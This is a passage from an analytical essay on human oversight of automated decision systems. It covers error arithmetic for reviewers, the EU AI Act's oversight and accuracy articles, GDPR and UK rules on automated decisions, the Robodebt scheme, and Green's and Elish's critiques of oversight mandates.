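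The pressure tank described earlier needed protection that failed at most 5 times in every 10,000 pressure rises. If an operator with a separate alarm handles nine of every ten rises, the automatic relief system may fail in 5 of every 1,000 of the rest, so it needs SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. But if the alarm and the relief system share a pressure sensor, one broken sensor disables both. IEC therefore does not allow credit for an alarm that shares a sensor with the automatic safety system.

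By this measure, the officials who correct 60 percent of errors reduce them by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, before counting the errors they add. They would need to correct 90 percent to reach a factor of 10. A plant operator also has an advantage over them, because she has an alarm to alert her to a problem and instructions for handling it. A reviewer who has to find unmarked errors among thousands of correct outputs should probably get less credit than the operator, unless somebody has measured the share of errors the reviewer corrects.

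### Referring the uncertain cases

An office can also review selectively, by having the system decide the cases it is sure of and refer the rest to a person. The usual threshold comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a referral costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the errors she may still make. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore refer the case if

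1 − p ≥ c, or equivalently p ≤ 1 − c.

With a referral cost of c = 0.1, the system refers every case in which it is at most 90 percent sure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that a referral must cost less than an error, since otherwise the system should always decide. The cost can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), and it should, because a case that is hard for the system may be just as hard for the reviewer.

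Suppose the aid program refers 10,000 of its 100,000 decisions to the same officials, and these contain 1,500 of its 2,000 errors. With d still at 60 percent and f at 3 percent, the officials correct 900 errors, miss 600 and add 255. The cases they never see contain another 500 errors, so 1,355 remain in total. The officials now correct more errors than they add because 15 percent of the cases they review contain an error, rather than 2 percent, which raises the break-even f to over 10 percent. They also have ten times as long for each case, and they find errors often enough to keep looking.

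The rule depends on calibration, but only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c = 0.2, the system should make the decision itself whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration is not enough, however, because the program's confidence must also be lower when it is wrong than when it is right. If the aid program reported 98 percent confidence in every decision, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the office would have no way to choose which cases to refer.

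Referral fails when the system assigns high confidence to its errors. If the 10,000 referred cases contained only 200 errors, as a random selection would, the final total would be 2,174 errors, more than with no review. For example, a triage tool may give high confidence to a wrong prediction that a patient with a new disease can wait, and no nurse would receive the case. The office can detect such errors only by also checking some of the cases that the system did not refer.

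*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this combination for the American food aid programme. The simulation first assumed that the AI flagged 80 percent of the errors it could in principle detect and that staff corrected 80 percent of those flagged, then varied the AI's detection rate. At 60 percent detection, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed others. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combination was more vulnerable to staff failing to correct flagged errors, because nobody looked at those cases again. Though only a simulation, it suggests that some ordinary review is worth keeping even when the flags are good.

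### Reliability, review or a safe state

An organisation has to know which errors remain before it can decide what to improve. Each row below changes one figure in the invented case where officials review everything.

| Change | Total errors | Harm if an error left counts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,740 | 10,940 |
| System errs half as often (e = 1%) | 3,370 | 6,970 |
| Officials miss half as many errors (d = 80%) | 3,340 | 6,940 |
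| Officials make half as many wrong overrides (f = 1.5%) | 2,270 | 9,470 |

If all errors are equally bad, the office should first reduce wrong overrides, or stop reviewing every case. If missed errors are ten times as bad, the table shows almost the same benefit from a more reliable program as from a more observant official. In practice, the more reliable program would probably help less than the table shows, because officials who see fewer errors tend to catch a smaller share of them.

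Investing in a more reliable system is better than adding human review when reviewers have no time to act or tend to miss the same cases as the system. But total harm can still rise if use of the system grows faster than its error rate falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Added review is more valuable when the reviewer knows something the system does not, such as when a nurse can see that a patient is turning grey.

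Switching a system to a safe state is the best protection when a simple device can detect the danger and stopping does little harm. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a plant needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she believed nobody should build the plant.

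The benefits office has a safe state for families who already receive payments. If the program proposes a cut, the office could keep paying the old amount until an official decides the case. The office would overpay some families, but no family would lose money because an official was slow. A new applicant has no earlier payment to continue, so she still depends on the program being right or on an official noticing that it is wrong.

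## What civil law requires

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of a program that a benefits office uses to decide who gets aid, because the Act lists that use as high-risk. This will apply even if, as in the invented case, officials who review every decision add more errors than they remove. The office can still choose the form of oversight, such as reviewing only the uncertain cases, because the Act specifies what overseers must be able to do but not how often they must do it.

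### Articles 14, 15 and 26

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. They can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable its overseers to:

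- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state

The Article does not define "effectively" or specify whether overseers must be in the loop or on the loop, how much time they need or how many errors they should catch. A provider could therefore supply everything on the list and still have overseers who miss most of the system's errors. The item on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, a warning about discrimination made no visible difference.

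The stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two people to confirm each match separately, is easier to check. Suppose a camera system raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct. Each checker confirms 95 percent of the correct matches and 10 percent of the wrong ones. One checker would confirm 19 correct matches and 8 wrong ones. Two independent checkers would both confirm about 18 correct matches and, on average, fewer than one wrong one. If the first checker strongly influences the second, about 4 wrong matches could be confirmed. The Act requires separate verification but does not specify whether the second checker may know the first one's answer.

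Lawmakers can also waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exception could apply to many of the uses the rule was meant to cover.

Article 15, as reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the metric they used. They must make the system as resilient as possible to faults and to attacks, such as attempts to corrupt its training data. If the system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that biased outputs become future inputs.

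The Act does not specify which measure of accuracy a provider should use, what level is appropriate or how much testing must support the claim. The provider of a triage tool could declare only its overall accuracy, which reveals little about how many urgent patients it misses. The Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods of measurement. Still, the duty to declare a figure is useful, because a hospital can test the tool against it and complain if the tool falls short.

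Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also use the system according to the instructions, monitor it, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties roughly match two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, causal power and epistemic access. But the Article sets no specific qualification or maximum caseload. The four reviewers with 1.6 minutes for each alert might all be competent, trained and authorised, so an inspector who objected to their workload would have to argue that "support" includes enough time. The Article also does not require anyone to re-examine a sample of their decisions. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* also finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight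 but is less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI.

A more general duty has become weaker. From February 2025, providers and deployers of all AI systems had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26, so the overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent. It also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, which could address caseload.

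### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent conformity check.

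Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an employer cannot take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category by having a recruiter confirm every recommendation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement does not affect the classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. The draft also treats several systems, including AI agents, as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the category by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless.

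This reading is sensible because, if any human involvement removed high-risk status, a recruiter who approved everything unread would free the provider from the duty to make effective oversight possible. The division of work can still matter, though, because the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk. A program that only sorts applications by date performs a narrow procedural task and may not count as high-risk. The exemption never covers a program that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates their personal characteristics.

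The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by February 2026. It consulted on a draft from 19 May to 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* still described them as a draft in July. The guidelines will not bind the courts even once they are final.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the main duties. The dates most relevant to oversight and reliability are now as follows.

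| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products regulated under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already on the market |

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that have to enforce the rules.

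Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for private employers indefinitely without complying with Article 14. The rule spares firms from rebuilding products that work, but it gives them a reason to put off major improvements, since the improved version would have to comply. The benefits office's program must comply by August 2030 even if its design does not change.

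Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 adds criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk systems. These penalties make it more urgent to define terms such as "effectively" and "appropriate", which are so open that they are a poor basis for a criminal charge.

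### How standards fill in the law

Much of that definition will come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's FAQ, this moves the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities, who must assume the system complies unless they can show that it does not.

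Suppose the triage tool's provider has to defend a limit of 2 percent missed patients. If a standard prescribes how to choose and test the limit, the provider may only have to show that it followed that method. Otherwise, it must persuade the authority that the limit is appropriate. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they have to prove compliance in another way.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, and it starts only when the European Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A certificate for an international standard does not have the same effect. For example, the Commission considers the goals of ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known AI management standard, too different from the Act's quality management requirements, and therefore asked for a new standard.

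| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | 14 | Draft; public comments due by 7 October |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| Risk management | 9 | Draft |

EN 18286 was the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Providers cannot yet benefit from a similar presumption that their products can be effectively overseen.

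The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. That month the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that the proposal would also let companies use some interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree to the proposal, so it may come too late for December 2027.

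Because the Act leaves so much open, the people who draft the standards have considerable influence over what it requires in practice. Commission officials observe the drafting committees but do not write the text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness in the drafting.

### Decisions without a person

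The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has covered automated decisions since 2018, and it treats human involvement quite differently from the AI Act. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a researcher who suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR. The comparison is useful, but partly as a warning.

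Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

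Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the AI Act's high-risk category, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives companies a reason to employ somebody who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea in 2023, when it found that Uber staff's involvement in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

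In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated a woman's credit score, but a person at a bank made the final decision on her loan. The agency, SCHUFA, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. The bank refused the loan after receiving the woman's score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

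On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank. The bank didn't know how the score worked because SCHUFA, the credit agency, had calculated it.

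The ruling makes it harder to avoid legal obligations by appointing a nominal reviewer, but the judges did not specify how much reliance is "strong". Agreement rates alone cannot settle this, as the example of the clerk who confirmed every score shows. A test of heavy reliance would also miss some harmful influence, because the professionals in the European experiment often rejected the AI's advice but were still swayed by its bias.

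In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would weaken one of the main arguments against full automation. Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that the Council had agreed its position on the wider proposal to simplify data protection law. The change will become law only if Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

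### The British test

The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

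This puts into statute what EU law leaves to guidelines and courts, so a British company can hardly argue that a clerk clicking "confirm" is enough. But the consequences of failing the test are milder than before. The Act keeps strict limits on decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. For most other significant decisions, companies may automate fully if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if asked.

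An advantage of human review on request over reviewing every decision is that the reviewer should see a higher share of errors, because people are more likely to complain about decisions that seem wrong to them. The applicant may also supply facts the program lacked. But review on request misses errors in people's favour and errors that people do not notice or do not dare to contest.

### American states and South Korea

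California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, have until January 2027 to comply. The main duties apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To avoid that label, a business needs a person who

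- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

If nobody does all of this, the business must generally notify people beforehand, explain how it uses the technology if they ask, and let them opt out. In some cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. An auditor could check the three conditions by asking the person to interpret a few outputs, looking at which files she opened, and finding decisions she changed. But like the EU's rules, the conditions don't set a minimum time for each decision or a share of errors the person must catch.

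California also has a 2026 law on firing decisions made by AI alone. Its governor had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025. Any such law depends on what "alone" means. If a manager signs every dismissal a program proposes, a court would need something like the regulator's three conditions to tell whether the manager made the decisions.

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that would have let people appeal harmful decisions and, where technically feasible, have a person review them. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower act that applies from January 2027. The new act keeps a right to human review, but only to the extent that review is commercially reasonable. A company with a million applicants could argue that it can't afford many reviewers, although a repeated error at such a company would affect the most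 people.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires the businesses responsible to manage risks, explain results where technically possible, have people supervise the system and keep records of these measures. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Korean companies therefore currently face much smaller penalties for poor supervision than European companies will from December 2027.

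### Vehicles without a driver

Road vehicles are a partial exception to the demand for live oversight. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply directly to cars and certain other products. The European Union intends to later add corresponding requirements to the laws for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, with new AI requirements to apply by August 2028.

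Earlier rules for automated cars still relied on the driver. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch the road. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over and must normally allow at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car itself. The operator at Tempe had 0.2 seconds after the alert, and her car had no such fallback.

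A robotaxi has no driver who can be asked to take over. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the forum that adopts UN vehicle rules. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and a safety case. Authorities would check both and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer would have to monitor and report how it performs on the road. These requirements mainly concern reliability, as the EU expert group's rule would suggest for a system that nobody can correct in time.

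People still have a role in some of these arrangements. Under a German law of 2021, a driverless car needs a "technical supervisor" who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who does not have to watch it constantly. The supervisor's role has much the same limits as that of a robotaxi operator's remote assistants.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a reliability standard based on human driving without requiring a human in the car. The safety principles under the Act must aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This baseline is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash comparisons, but harder to measure because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone.

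Regulators can more easily drop the requirement for a live human overseer for self-driving cars than for systems used in hiring or public benefits. Crashes are visible, and authorities can calculate how often they happen per mile driven. An employer that automated its rejections would have no comparable record of mistakes, so a safety case for a hiring tool would lack the evidence that makes a robotaxi's safety case convincing.

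## Arguments for and against mandating human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions on jobs, loans and benefits, where mistakes rarely leave as clear a record as a car crash does. Supporters have at least four reasons for such mandates, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four reasons to require a person

The most familiar argument for mandating human oversight is that people can catch a system's errors, but it holds only if oversight improves results. In the hypothetical benefits office, officials corrected 1,200 wrong decisions but overturned 2,940 correct ones. Judged on results alone, the office would do better without their oversight, unless a missed error does much more harm than a wrong override.

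Respect for the person being judged is a separate reason to require human oversight. A man who loses his benefit because he missed an appointment may want to explain to an official that his daughter was in hospital, even though the official could listen properly and still decide wrongly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticises most oversight mandates but accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also notes that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

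A mandate can also ensure that someone is accountable for a decision and has to give reasons for it and defend them before a tribunal. It can also preserve an agency's ability to stop using a faulty program. An agency that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand may have to keep running the program because it has no replacement.

Only the argument that overseers catch errors requires them to be accurate. Experiments in which people followed biased advice or missed planted errors therefore do little to weaken the arguments based on respect, accountability and the ability to stop a system. But an overseer still needs to pay attention to show respect, have some power over a decision to answer for it, and have authority and a fallback to stop a system. A clerk who confirms every score without reading it meets none of these conditions. Legislators who value a hearing for its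 own sake must also decide how many extra errors they would accept to provide one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a government removing human checks. From 2015 the Department of Human Services tried to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Its software compared the fortnightly income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

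Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while claiming no benefits, then earned nothing and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income of A$19,500 averages A$750 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having hidden A$750 a fortnight while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

Compliance officers would normally have investigated such a mismatch and contacted the person. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, found that the online version introduced in 2016 involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*). By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

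Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

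IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". This is plausible, because an officer who phoned the student's employer would have found that she owed nothing. Officers also limit the damage a bad rule can do because they work slowly. If a proper check takes an hour, checking 20,000 notices a week would have required about 540 full-time officers.

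But Robodebt does not isolate the effect of removing people, because the rule itself was unlawful. Carney explains that the department used averages in place of actual fortnightly income, made people disprove their debts and lacked enough evidence to claim the money. An officer told to accept the averaged figure unless someone produced old payslips would have issued the same debts. BTW Media points out that later versions of the scheme involved more staff. However, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, confirms that the government kept raising debts solely on averages until November 2019. In 2016, people lost an officer's inquiry into their case, and later staff involvement did not restore it for everyone.

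The scheme also shows that the ability to stop a system is of little use on its own. Ministers could have halted the scheme at any time and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for almost three more years.

In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would have to offer a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and publish their rules so that independent experts could examine them. It did not ask for a human to decide every case. The commission also suggested a body to audit automated decisions, and wanted managers to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that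 it promised only to consider the framework and the audit body. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed.

### Green's argument

If removing people is dangerous, requiring them seems the obvious remedy. Green argues that it can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, fourteen stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so audits and later policy reviews fall outside his criticism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

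1. Governments accept risky algorithms on the condition that people will correct errors and bias and allow for individual circumstances.
2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore reassures politicians and the public without making the system safe, and agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.
4. When such an algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.
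5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard.

Green supports the second premise with evidence from real institutions as well as experiments. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. Green mentions one exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a tool's errors. The Swedish trial of breast screening is another favourable case, at least for people and AI working together. These exceptions mean the premise does not always hold, but Green needs only a presumption that oversight fails until someone shows that it works, and the evidence supports that presumption.

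The third premise is a political claim with weaker support. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court trusted judges to use their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any.

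Green is right that the court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and that judges' discretion did not resolve them, though a defender of the court could reply that a score might decide a close case and still make no difference in this one. The example cannot show how often agencies would give up an algorithm if they had no overseer to point to. Australia's government launched the online version of Robodebt without one.

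In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that oversight under the EU's AI Act is meant to reduce risk and also to build trust, which would encourage people to adopt AI. If the oversight did not work, it would encourage adoption without protecting anyone.

Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify every system. If a city objects to police tracking people by their faces, an officer who corrects every false match only makes the tracking more efficient.

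### Justifying the system first

Green proposes that each agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no level of accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much tests and openness about the algorithm justify trusting it.

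| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests low-cost experiments with members of the public to find problems, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring once it is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

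Robodebt would probably have failed the written justification requirement. Calculating what someone owes takes little discretion, but the algorithm was untrustworthy, and the department could have discovered this by checking a few hundred debts based on averaged income against actual payslips.

However, the justification will be honest only if the agency is. Murray and colleagues report that one department failed to give adequate information about the scheme to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Carney describes an almost total breakdown of tribunals, ombudsman offices and other checks. An agency that misleads an ombudsman could also mislead a city council, and elected politicians who want the savings may not look closely. Public reports would at least give critics something to examine before the agency sends the first letter.

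### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error, meaning the operators' error, although people had also designed the control room and neglected the pipe.

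Elish expected the same after the Uber crash in Tempe. The police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. She was partly to blame, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash that also depended on her employer's decisions.

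Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a widely reported accident. She writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and does not claim that courts assign blame the same way.

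Her argument weakens the case for mandates as a way to hold someone accountable for decisions. A law can easily make a named person accountable, but it may be the wrong person. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to give officers the task of finding the one correct match in 25.

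### How mandates could work better

Supporters of mandates can accept much of this criticism and ask for better mandates. A mandate can place duties on those who design and buy a system, as the AI Act does, instead of only requiring a person to be present. This answers part of Elish's objection, because an investigator can then ask whether the provider gave the overseer enough time and information. A gap remains if the provider never has to show that overseers succeed. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, whether or not pilots usually manage to do so in that time. Certifying the pilot and autopilot together would close this gap and would be the kind of test Green wants.

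Johann Laux, who leads a project on implementing human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from democratic theory, which holds that voters can reasonably trust a government because its constitution builds in distrust by limiting terms of office, dividing power and letting courts intervene. Laux argues that overseers should similarly justify their role with evidence, serve for limited periods where they audit a company, share some decisions, answer to courts and work in the open, and that no single oversight body should hold all the power.

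These safeguards can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Shared decisions protect against one corrupt overseer, but groups can amplify their members' mistakes. Laux thinks two people are too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgements. That seems too pessimistic when both people must agree, since two independent checkers in the earlier camera example removed nearly all the wrong matches and lost only one correct match.

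Another reply is to let the system decide and allow people to appeal. Robodebt allowed appeals, and tribunals repeatedly rejected its income averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the scheme continued. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* adds that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could hardly tell whether it was wrong.

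Even an effective appeals process helps few people if most don't appeal. Suppose a faulty rule produces 10,000 wrong debts, 5 percent of those affected appeal, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the debts they see. Only 400 people benefit. If the agency had to suspend the rule after losing a few appeals on the same ground, the other 9,600 could benefit too. The commission's recommendations would partly address this. Under them, the agency would bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials, the tribunal would publish important decisions, and debt recovery would generally pause during a dispute.

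The reviewer also needs the power to decide. The New Daily describes an Australian system in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the software then decides again. Carney concludes that recent reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have done too little to prevent large-scale harm.

### Four rules a legislator could choose

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs | What an inspector can verify | Who favours it |
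|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides | A hearing and someone to answer for the result; accuracy only if the person judges well | Staff time and delay in every case | Who decided, which files she opened and for how long | Canada's government, for high-impact federal decisions |
| A human can intervene | The ability to stop; protection from errors that someone notices in time | Monitoring, training and working controls | Whether the controls work and overseers catch planted errors | The EU, for high-risk systems; makers of American risk-assessment tools |
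| A human reviews on request | A hearing for people who complain | Staff time in disputed cases; harm before the review | How many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win | The UK, for most significant automated decisions |
| A reliability threshold, with no live overseer | Everyone, from the errors that the test measures | Testing and monitoring; no hearing | The error rate, if someone can establish the right answers | Regulators of driverless vehicles; Green, for rule-bound decisions and trustworthy algorithms |

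Companies object mainly to the cost of having a human decide. Anthropic argues that having a human approve each of an agent's actions adds friction without necessarily improving safety, and Colorado's legislators limited the right to human review to what is commercially reasonable. The objection is strong when decisions are numerous and trivial but weak for dismissals, because an employer who dismisses 50 people a year can spend an hour on each.

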